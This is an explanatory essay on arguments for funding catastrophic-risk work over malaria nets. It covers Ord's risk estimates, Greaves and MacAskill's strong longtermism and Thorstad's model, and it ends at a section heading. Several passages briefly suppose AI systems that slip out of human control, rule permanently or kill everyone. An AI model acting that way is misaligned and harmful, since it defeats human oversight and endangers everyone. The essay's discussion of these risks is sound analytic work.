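# Formal and informal arguments for prioritising long-term catastrophic risks, and the case for funding AI risk

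## The question and the terms it is argued in

People who argue for prioritising catastrophic risks think governments, foundations or individual donors should spend more on preventing worldwide disasters, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or a loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), even where that leaves less for other good causes. Some base this on a theory of what the present generation owes to the far future. Others think the danger to people now alive is reason enough, without any moral philosophy.

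A donor with $1 million might have to choose between bed nets against malaria and AI safety research, meaning technical and policy work to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for 92 million insecticide-treated nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the charity evaluator expects to prevent about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death prevented, or about 240 deaths prevented for the donor's $1 million. The estimate has a wide margin of error. GiveWell's best guess is that the grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its standard benchmark, and the middle half of its range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times.

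AI safety research has no such price, but the donor can work out what it would have to achieve. Suppose its only benefit is to make less likely a catastrophe that would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive. To match the nets, $1 million would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by 240 divided by eight billion, or three in a hundred million. At the same rate, a billion dollars would lower it by 0.003 percentage points. (This counts every death alike. Nets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so a donor who counts years of life would ask somewhat more of the research.)

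A donor who chooses the research therefore has to believe that such a catastrophe is a real possibility and that another million dollars would reduce its probability by at least that amount. This calculation does not yet include the benefit to future generations.

### Basic terms

The comparison relies on *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme with a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 people and a 99 percent chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 lives, so by this measure it beats a programme that is certain to save eight. Many people hesitate to choose by expected value when the probabilities are tiny. It helps to ask which probability is tiny, because the donor above makes only a tiny difference to the risk, but the risk itself may be large.

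An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *The Precipice* (2020), which did much to spread the term, the philosopher Toby Ord lists two such losses besides extinction: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out. He deliberately leaves out new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually emerge from them. *Global catastrophic risk* is a wider term that covers any risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 3 and 6 percent of the world's population, which makes it a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

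*Longtermism* is the view that making the distant future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today, a definition close to the publisher's description of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). *Strong longtermism* holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Its best-known defence, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, starts with a philanthropist much like the donor above: Shivani has $10,000 and will fund whatever improves the world most. Thornley's digest of that paper, *Summary*, separates a claim about the value of our actions from a claim about what we should do. A reader could accept that most of the value at stake lies in the far future and still think that promises, or duties to people close by, come first. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal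 and Expansive Longtermism*, use "longtermism" to mean the strong thesis.

*Person-affecting views* hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. In the versions relevant here, failing to create people harms nobody, so extinction is bad for those who die in it, but the absence of their descendants is no further loss. A donor with such a view can still care a great deal about extinction, because it would kill eight billion people.

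### Formal and informal arguments

A *formal argument* has numbered premises or an explicit model, so a critic can check each step separately. An *informal argument* relies on widely shared judgements and rough magnitudes, without a full moral theory or model. Formality is a matter of degree, and an argument's length is a poor guide to how formal it is.

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a good example of a short numerical argument. He explained it in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He saw about a 50 percent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10 percent. Because both numbers are stated, a sceptic can say exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts the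 50 percent but puts the chance of losing control at 2 percent arrives at 1 percent.

GiveWell's work on nets shows that a long model can rest on guesses. Its estimates draw on mortality data, net durability studies, delivery costs and the likely behaviour of other funders, which is hard to know. GiveWell (2025) called its estimate of how much an earlier net grant for the same country would speed up distribution "speculative", because it depended on guesses about what would happen under different funding scenarios. The estimate for the 2026 grant depends heavily on a similar judgement. The money goes towards 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only about 46 million as additional, since it expects that the Global Fund, an international health financier, would otherwise have bought some itself.

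Funders can check afterwards whether malaria nets worked, but they have no such check for AI safety research. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* reports that, for the new grant, staff compared their assumptions about past campaigns with a national survey and found a fall in malaria infections close to the one they had predicted. They also commissioned household interviews to confirm that the nets had arrived. No survey can count the existential catastrophes that research prevented. Setting out the AI argument in premises makes its guesses easier to find but does not replace them with measurements.

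### Persuasion, cost-benefit tests and cause comparisons

People use arguments about catastrophic risk for three purposes, and much confusion comes from judging an argument against a purpose its author did not have.

One purpose of these arguments is to persuade people to take the risk seriously. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people in the field had often made their case in a "mathsy" way, multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of lives. He thought they could reach far more people by pointing out that an existential catastrophe would destroy everything those people value, including the traditions they have tried to protect. He may well be right about what persuades people, but whether an argument is persuasive is a separate question from whether its premises are good. Someone can also agree that extinction would be terrible without agreeing to spend any particular amount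 on preventing it.

A *cost-benefit test* sets a higher standard, requiring that a measure's benefits to people now alive exceed its cost. Government officials put a money value on small reductions in people's risk of dying, add up those values across the population and compare the total with the measure's cost.

A *cause comparison* puts the donor's question, which is whether the next dollar does more good on one problem than on the best alternative. The relevant quantity is *marginal cost-effectiveness*, the good that the next dollar does, given what others are already spending. Two lines are enough to show how a measure can pass the cost-benefit test and lose the cause comparison:

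- Measure A costs $1 million and brings benefits worth $3 million, so it passes the cost-benefit test.
- Measure B costs $1 million and brings benefits worth $10 million, so a donor who can afford only one should fund B.

Charity evaluators routinely apply this standard. When GiveWell made the 2026 grant, it was funding only programmes that did at least six times as much good per dollar as its benchmark. A programme at three times the benchmark would fall short, even though it does plenty of good. Similarly, a convincing proof that governments spend too little on AI safety would not settle whether the donor should fund research or nets. A government can often pay for both A and B out of a larger budget, but the donor has $1 million, and every dollar for research is a dollar less for nets.

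Existing spending affects the case for both nets and AI safety. GiveWell estimates that without the 2026 grant, roughly 16 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no mass net campaign in 2027–2029, which is a large part of why the money does so much. The donor needs an equivalent estimate for AI safety, which some large funders already support heavily. One of them is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also paying $212 million of the $276 million for the nets. A funder of that size can avoid an all-or-nothing choice through *worldview diversification*, which means splitting a budget between sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of following only the most favoured one. Our donor could split the $1 million too, but would still have to decide how much to give to each cause.

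### Moral and empirical premises

Every version of the case combines a moral premise about how much future people count with empirical premises about how likely the catastrophe is and how far funding reduces that likelihood. The donor's calculation shows how the two kinds of premise differ.

If only people now alive count, the research has to lower the probability of catastrophe by three in a hundred million to match the nets. Now let the donor also count a trillion future people who will live only if humanity survives, and give each of them the same weight as someone alive today. The trillion is an arbitrary round number. The required reduction falls to about 2.4 in ten billion, which is more than a hundred times smaller. Whether the donors then disagree depends on what the research achieves:

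| Reduction in risk from $1 million | Donor who counts only people now alive | Donor who also counts a trillion future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Research | Research |
| One in a billion | Nets | Research |
| One in a hundred billion | Nets | Nets |

The moral disagreement doesn't affect the decision at one in a million, which is the situation people have in mind when they say the case needs no philosophy of the far future, but it settles the decision at one in a billion. The donor can't use moral theory to work out which row is true. If the research achieves nothing, it has no value even when a trillion future people are counted, and if it backfires (for instance by speeding up dangerous systems), a larger future makes the harm greater.

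The number of future people is partly an empirical question, because it depends on whether humanity survives later centuries as well. A constant risk of one in six per century would leave only about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries. Ord does not expect the risk to stay constant. He argues that humanity will either reduce it or fail within a handful of centuries. The more hopeful possibility is called the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall permanently to a very low level.

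### Ord's estimates

Many later calculations borrow their probabilities from *The Precipice*. The interview by Wiblin and colleagues goes through its table of estimates for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate (2020) |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with humanity's) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
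| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

Ord calls these figures "my own subjective estimates" and does not claim that readers of his book must share them. He gives numbers because words such as "serious" could mean anything from one in a million to one in ten. He also acknowledges that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3 to 30 percent.

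The evidence behind the rows is very unequal. Astronomers have tracked most of the large asteroids near the Earth. Natural risks as a whole also have a track record, because humanity has survived them for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be much lower than 1 percent per century, unless it has recently risen. AI has no such record, so its figure depends on *AI timelines*, forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level, and on a guess about how humanity would fare afterwards.

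Ord's one in six is his estimate of the probability of "existential catastrophe", which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. He dates a catastrophe from the moment when humanity can no longer avert it, which may come long before the deaths. Readers often take the figure for the probability that everyone dies. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) refers only to extinction, although the article itself reports that Ord was estimating existential catastrophe. Multiplying one in six by eight billion lives will overstate the expected deaths this century.

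Ord's figure of one in six includes the response he expects from people as the dangers become plainer. If they mostly go on ignoring the dangers, he puts the risk at about one in three. The difference is his guess at how much all of humanity's additional efforts will reduce the total risk. It is not an estimate of what one more million dollars from our donor would do.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said that none of his main estimates had moved far. He thought the risk from climate change was down, the risk from nuclear war was up, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. His estimate for AI had moved little even though the leading systems had changed a great deal. The book had concentrated on agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing and are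 not inherently agents. The book's scenario therefore no longer applied directly, though Ord expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of the new models.

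## Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism

The donor's figure of a trillion future people was arbitrary. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill replace it with estimates of how many people there could be. They then estimate the cost of lowering the risk of catastrophe and compare the expected benefit with that of spending the same money on malaria nets. Their paper is the fullest formal case for prioritising the far future. It builds on two older arguments, by the philosophers Derek Parfit and Nick Bostrom, about why extinction might be far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone.

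### Parfit and Bostrom

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes, each worse than the last. They were peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to disagree, but he thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, even though the latter involves 99 times as many additional deaths. His reason was that survivors could rebuild, whereas extinction would also end all the history that might have followed.

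Most people do disagree with Parfit at first. In a study reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), a British sample compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people (Parfit's figure was 99), and one that kills everyone. Among participants who ranked these from best to worst in that order, as Parfit did, only 23 percent thought the difference between 80 percent dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 percent dying. The share was 50 percent in a group reminded that humanity could otherwise have a long future, and 77 percent in a group told that this future would be far better than today. Much of the disagreement with Parfit therefore seems to come from what people picture when they think of extinction, and less from a firm view that future people don't count.

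Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many future lives extinction would prevent. He supposed that about ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly ten trillion stars, so every second of delay in settling it would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom still concluded that standard utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should make safety their first priority, ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a minute fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses everything. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so by this reasoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

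Bostrom's conclusion about what utilitarians should do applies only if they can affect the risk, and it does little to establish whether anyone can. Greaves and MacAskill try to show that people can affect it at a reasonable cost, and that non-utilitarians also have reason to care about it.

### The claim about value

Greaves and MacAskill released *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a working paper, and it became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. The figures here come from the working paper's June 2021 version.

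The paper's claim about value is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does most of its good there. "The far future" means everything after about a century from now. An option's value is judged on the information available when someone chooses, so a lucky outcome doesn't count in its favour.

Both parts follow from the claim that the most good we can do for the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times the most good we can do for the near future. Suppose the best near-term option is worth 1 unit and the best long-term option is worth 100. An option within 10 percent of the best overall must then be worth at least 90. At most 1 of those 90 units can be a near-term benefit, so at least 89 must come from the far future.

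Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism only for a society or individual with money to spend on any cause, and for a person choosing a career. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that the long term may dominate in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Greaves and Tarsney likewise find that the standard arguments establish a minimal longtermism but not a more expansive kind, and they leave open which is more plausible. Our donor's choice is among the decisions that even a narrow version of longtermism covers.

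### The calculation

Greaves and MacAskill take malaria nets as roughly the best available option for improving the near future. At about $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They leave out any effects the nets might have in later centuries.

For the far future they need an expected number of future lives, and they offer three:

- The main estimate is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. They consider any reasonable estimate to be at least this high, because even a small chance that humanity settles the galaxy adds an enormous number of lives to the average.
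- The low estimate is 10¹⁸. Someone would arrive at it by giving a one-in-a-billion chance to humans settling the Solar System and no chance at all to anything larger.
- The restricted estimate is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion. It assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years, with no settlement of space and no conscious digital minds.

They then estimate how much spending could reduce the risk from AI. They assume a 0.1 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, which is lower than the 1 to 10 percent they report from expert judgement and a hundredth of Ord's figure. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen. The $1 billion would therefore lower the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100, a ten-millionth of that sum, would lower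 it by one in a trillion. Multiplying this by the number of future lives gives the AI row below. The other rows come from similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics.

| Lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
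| NASA's asteroid survey up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Malaria nets, near-term benefits only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the main and low estimates, every long-term option beats the nets. On the restricted estimate, AI safety still beats them by a factor of 4,000, but the pandemic spending does slightly worse than nets and a further search for asteroids does far worse. NASA's past survey also beats nets, but a donor can't fund that now.

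The result is weakest for asteroid detection, where the evidence is strongest, because astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth and what it costs to find them. For AI, Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide the estimate. If a reader rejects space settlement and digital minds as too speculative, the case therefore depends almost wholly on AI, and on two numbers that Greaves and MacAskill chose by judgement.

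### From value to obligation

A claim about value doesn't yet tell anyone what to do. Most people accept some *side constraints*, prohibitions such as the one against torture that hold even when breaking them would do more good. They also believe in *personal prerogatives*, which allow people to give special weight to their own lives, families and projects. Greaves and MacAskill connect value to obligation with a short argument:

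1. If a great deal of good is at stake, no serious side constraint stands in the way and the personal prerogatives involved are fairly minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all of these conditions.
3. Therefore, in those decisions, one ought to choose an option close to the best.

Add the claim about value, and it follows that one ought to choose an option close to the best for the far future.

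The premise about stakes is weaker than critics often assume. It allows minor prerogatives to give way when the stakes are high, as when a war obliges people to give up luxuries or live apart from their families, but it doesn't permit atrocities for the sake of the future. Greaves and MacAskill raise the example of the French Revolution, and reply that liberal democracy could have come to France without the Reign of Terror. In *Staking our future*, Mogensen (2019) criticised an earlier and stronger version of the premise, in which high stakes tend to make constraints and prerogatives insignificant by comparison. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity*, an essay supporting the newer wording, calls it "extremely modest".

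The claim that today's decisions meet the conditions is easiest to accept for our donor, who has already decided to give away the $1 million. Funding research instead of nets costs the donor nothing more and breaks no promise. The claim is less clearly true of decisions about how much of their income people should give, or how much a government should take from present citizens for the sake of later ones. Some philosophers think the argument demands too much of governments. Greaves and MacAskill answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it.

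### Tiny probabilities

Suppose someone can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, a thousand times that of the certain option, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let the 1,000 die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory *fanatical* if it always favours such gambles once the number of lives at stake is large enough, and many readers suspect that strong longtermism depends on a fanatical theory.

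Greaves and MacAskill reply first that the probabilities are not so small. On their figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride is about one in a million, yet wearing a helmet to reduce it isn't considered fanatical. The reply is weaker for a single donor. At the same rate, a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

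Their other reply, taken from the philosophers Beckstead and Thomas, is that every way of avoiding fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Someone who starts with a large, certain benefit could be offered a series of trades, each for a very slightly lower chance of a much larger benefit. If they accept every trade, they end up with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. To avoid that, they have to turn down a trade at some point, however much larger the benefit, because its probability is very slightly lower. Such a refusal seems hard to defend, though so does letting the 1,000 people die. Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

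The calculation depends on two small probabilities. The first is the chance that humanity has a future in space, which the main estimate includes. The restricted estimate gives that future no weight, and AI safety still comes out far ahead. The second is the chance that a given sum makes the difference, which both estimates include. A donor who worries about this second probability might reasonably consider what the whole field achieves, since the gift adds to other people's money.

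### Cluelessness

People can seldom foresee the distant effects of what they do. Even a trip to the shops may change who meets whom, and so which people exist centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill think these effects cancel out in expectation for trivial choices, because nobody has any reason to expect the distant effects of going to the shops to be better or worse than those of staying at home. They argue that AI safety research is different because it aims at a particular result. They think it would be too pessimistic to assume that such research is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed.

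The case for funding AI safety research holds even if the research works much less well than assumed, provided it reduces the risk in expectation. Suppose $1 billion has a 60 percent chance of reducing the AI risk by 1 percent of its size, and a 40 percent chance of increasing it by as much. The expected reduction is then 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent, and on the restricted estimate the research still does the equivalent of saving 20 lives per $100. The chance of success could fall to about 50.01 percent before nets did as much good per dollar. Below 50 percent, the research would do harm in expectation, and the size of the future would multiply that harm.

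History gives some grounds for that deeper doubt. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. Those people might have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by force, and missed the value of science. Greaves and MacAskill reply that someone who knows they are overlooking things can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities and still choose rationally on what they know. The medieval longtermists may therefore have been rational, but that doesn't make their spending any more useful. A donor who wants to do good, not just choose sensibly, has reason to ask whether AI researchers are in a better position than the medieval longtermists were.

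Another version of the worry is that the probabilities are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill describe what a sceptic would have to believe for nets to be the better use of money. One such sceptic expects only 10¹⁴ future lives, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 percent, and thinks $1 billion would lower that chance by 0.001 percent of its size. On these numbers, AI safety spending saves the equivalent of 0.001 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill find this combination unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree. A sceptic might instead decline to give a single number and say that the evidence supports a range from slight harm to great benefit. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible range would reach low enough to undermine their case, though they are less sure of this than of their reply to the sceptic who gives exact numbers.

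### Effects that fade

The effects of most actions fade over time. If an action's predictable effects shrink fast enough, its near-term benefits will outweigh all its later effects, however long the future lasts.

Greaves and MacAskill answer that some states of the world last. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would not evolve again, but survival may also last a very long time. The world is not yet permanently in either state, so reducing the risk of extinction now has an effect that doesn't fade. They argue that rule by a superintelligent AI could also last, because software can copy itself and doesn't age. An authoritarian leader might build such a system to keep a favoured ideology in power.

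Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* makes the worry precise with a model in which someone makes a good lasting state more likely, but in any year an unrelated event might cancel the difference. For instance, an asteroid might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Tarsney finds that the longtermist option still does well for those who simply maximise expected value, but on some views about the future this is only because of tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

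A simplified version of this model, with a constant population, shows how long the effect of each kind of spending must last to match the nets on the 2021 figures. At ten billion lives per century, each year adds 100 million lives. Since $100 for AI safety lowers the risk by one in a trillion, it matches the nets if the effect covers 25 billion lives, which takes 250 years. The research therefore does more good than the nets as long as the yearly chance that its effect is cancelled stays below about 0.4 percent. Pandemic spending achieves so much less per dollar that its effect would have to last about 1.4 million years. Again, the case for AI safety looks far more robust than the case for pandemic spending because of the assumed effect of $1 billion on the risk.

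Discounting future welfare has the same effect as a yearly chance of cancellation. At 1 percent a year, the whole future of this constant population would count for no more than ten billion lives today. AI safety would then be worth 0.01 lives per $100, less than half as much as nets. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument fails if welfare is discounted at even a modest rate merely because it comes later. They reply that almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and 38 percent of the specialists in one survey endorsed a rate of zero.

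### Person-affecting and non-aggregative ethics

On person-affecting views, extinction is bad only for those who die in it. Bostrom had already applied such a view to his own argument. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 live to see humanity settle space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them. That would be an immense disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty and disease, and he concluded that a utilitarian who holds such a view should treat existential risk as "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

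Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI risk need not involve extinction. A superintelligent system or a permanent dictatorship might rule over a vast population, perhaps including conscious digital minds, and safety work could make those lives better. Someone can want the people who will exist anyway to be happy without thinking it good to create happy people. The reply also applies to pessimists who expect the future to contain more suffering than happiness. It fails for the strictest person-affecting views, on which outcomes containing different people can't be compared. It also doesn't apply to a catastrophe in which AI systems kill everyone and have no experiences of their own, because nobody would be left whose life could go better or worse. A person-affecting donor would then count only the deaths of people now alive.

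Non-aggregative views, which hold that small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a large benefit to one, raise a different difficulty. A donation to AI safety improves each future person's prospects only very slightly, so each of the trillions of future people has only a weak claim on the money, while a child who will die of malaria without a bed net has a very strong one.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this objection would also rule out some widely accepted duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to improve any other individual's prospects only slightly, yet many people think there was a duty to fight. They grant that nobody in their examples passes up the chance to save many identified people. But donors rarely know which children their bed nets will save, which weakens the contrast with charitable giving. Karri Heikkinen argues that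 strong longtermism conflicts so deeply with non-aggregative views that its supporters would do better to argue against those views than to adapt their own to them. If so, the case for strong longtermism depends more on a particular moral theory than Greaves and MacAskill suggest.

### The charge that the theory serves wealthy donors

Some critics object to longtermism on political grounds. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critique of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, criticises the view for reducing people, animals and the natural world to calculations about maximising value. Critics also argue that the theory suits the rich, because a technology billionaire can fund research into the future of technology and count it as worth more than any amount of poverty relief.

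This helps explain why the theory might attract money, but it is not evidence that the theory is true or false. The theory's demands are also not especially comfortable for the wealthy. If the argument is correct, people in rich countries owe far more to the future than they now give, and governments may have to do more as well.

The charge is stronger against the numerical estimates. Nobody can check afterwards whether $1 billion averted 1 percent of AI catastrophes, so a donor who likes the conclusion can keep believing the estimate. That is a good reason to want estimates from people who don't depend on the donor, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is lower.

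### Where a critic has to disagree

*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a shorter version that Greaves and MacAskill wrote with Elliott Thornley, begins with the astronomical number of people who could exist and adds that the importance of what happens doesn't depend on when it happens. Many readers will find this plausible but still feel that something is wrong, and the formal version makes it easier to identify what they disagree with. Someone who wants to keep funding bed nets can discount future welfare, reject gambles on small probabilities or refuse to add up small benefits to many people. They can also accept the claim about value but deny that it creates an obligation. Thinking the population estimates are too high isn't enough, unless they think even the restricted estimate is thousands of times too large.

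The simplest way to reject the argument is to deny that spending lowers the risk. Greaves and MacAskill assume that it does without trying to prove it, and they list their cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest parts of the case. In 2021 they could also point out that the field was very neglected, since the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. Additional money may do less good once others have paid for the best projects.

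Their assumption about spending also affects whether the case for the research depends on counting future people. On the 2021 figures, $1 million lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in a hundred million. If the catastrophe would kill the eight billion people now alive, that saves 80 of them in expectation. The same money spent on nets saves 250 at the paper's price, so a donor who counts only present people should buy nets. But suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent, the bottom of the expert range that Greaves and MacAskill cite, and $1 billion still removes 1 percent of that risk. Then $1 million spent on the research saves 800 present people in expectation, more than nets would.

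## Thorstad's model of extinction risk and the value of reducing it

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that people who care about the far future should often place less value on reducing extinction risk when that risk is higher, although most people assume the opposite. His reason is that if humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long even if it survives this one, so there is less future to save.

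Thorstad sets out the argument in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. He grants that future people count as much as present ones and that expected value is the right guide to choice, but he disputes the arithmetic used to estimate the value of reducing extinction risk.

### The simple model

The model builds on earlier work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, which Thorstad first extended in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Nothing of value happens after extinction.

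The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks as they are.

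1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Surviving this century is worth v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r.
3. The gain is f × r × v/r, which equals f × v.

The risk r cancels out, so the gain does not depend on it. If r is 20 percent and f is a tenth, the risk falls to 18 percent and the chance of survival rises by two percentage points. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If r is only 2 percent, the same effort raises the chance of survival by just 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is still a tenth of a century. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain no more than v.

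At ten billion lives per century, a tenth of a century equals a billion lives, so a measure that gained that much cheaply would be an excellent use of money. But a billion is far less than the trillions of lives that longtermists usually have in mind.

The pessimist's position gets worse if we compare reductions of equal percentage points. A pessimist might prefer this comparison because cutting a risk from 20 to 10 percent may be harder than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent. But taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth half a century when the risk is 2 percent, and only a twentieth of a century when it is 20 percent.

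Thorstad explained the idea with a medical example in *David Thorstad* (2025), an episode of Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert's podcast *Bio(un)ethical*. At 34, he would accept a gruelling cancer treatment for a 50 percent chance of recovery, because he could then expect to live for decades. At 95, he might choose hospice care instead. He thinks a species with a 20 percent chance of dying out each century is more like the older patient.

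The result is different for a donor who counts only people now alive. Cutting the risk by a tenth saves 160 million of them in expectation if the risk is 20 percent, and 16 million if it is 2 percent. A high estimate of the risk therefore strengthens the case based on present people, but not the case based on future people. Thorstad accepts that his argument does little to challenge measures that present people's interests already justify.

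### Growth and lasting reductions

The assumption that every century is worth the same is unrealistic, since later centuries may have more people or better lives. Thorstad tries a version in which the value of a century grows in a straight line, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, and another in which it grows with the square, so that the tenth is worth 100 times the first. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries at their present value:

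| How the value of a century changes | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows in a straight line | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with the square | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |

Growth increases the value of reducing extinction risk, and the increase is far larger for optimists than for pessimists. With quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent has about 11,000 times as much to gain as someone who puts it at 20 percent.

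People today might also be able to lower the risk in later centuries, for instance by founding institutions that last. Thorstad finds that removing all risk for the next ten centuries would add only ten centuries of value if the risk then returned to its old level. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent per century, would add about 0.56 of a century of value, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would add only 45 centuries.

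### The time of perils

The gain becomes much larger if the risk falls sharply after this century, to r′. Surviving this century is then worth v/r′ instead of v/r, so the gain is f × r × v/r′. With r at 20 percent, f at a tenth and r′ at 0.01 percent, the gain is 0.02 × 10,000, or 200 centuries, which is 2,000 times the gain in the simple model.

This is the time of perils hypothesis, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. It also restores the common-sense view that a higher risk makes action more valuable, because doubling r now doubles the gain. But this holds only if the danger passes quickly. The next table assumes a 20 percent risk during the dangerous period and, as before, cuts only this century's risk by a tenth:

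| Length of the dangerous period | Gain if later risk is 1% per century | Gain if later risk is 0.01% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 3 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries at this level, humanity will almost certainly die out before it ends, whatever happens in this century.

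The value of surviving this century depends heavily on the risk in later centuries. With ten billion lives per century, the model matches Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives if the risk settles at 0.01 percent per century after this one. If it stays at 20 percent, surviving this century secures only about 50 billion lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the effect of spending, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as the same amount spent on malaria nets would save, compared with 4,000 times as many under their restricted estimate. If their figures overestimate the effect of AI safety spending by a factor of two, the remaining advantage disappears.

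People who think present risk is high therefore have to assume the time of perils hypothesis, or something close to it, to conclude that reducing risk has astronomical value. Someone who thinks present risk is low could reach the same conclusion from growth alone, but would have to reject estimates like Ord's one in six.

### Why Thorstad doubts that risk will fall

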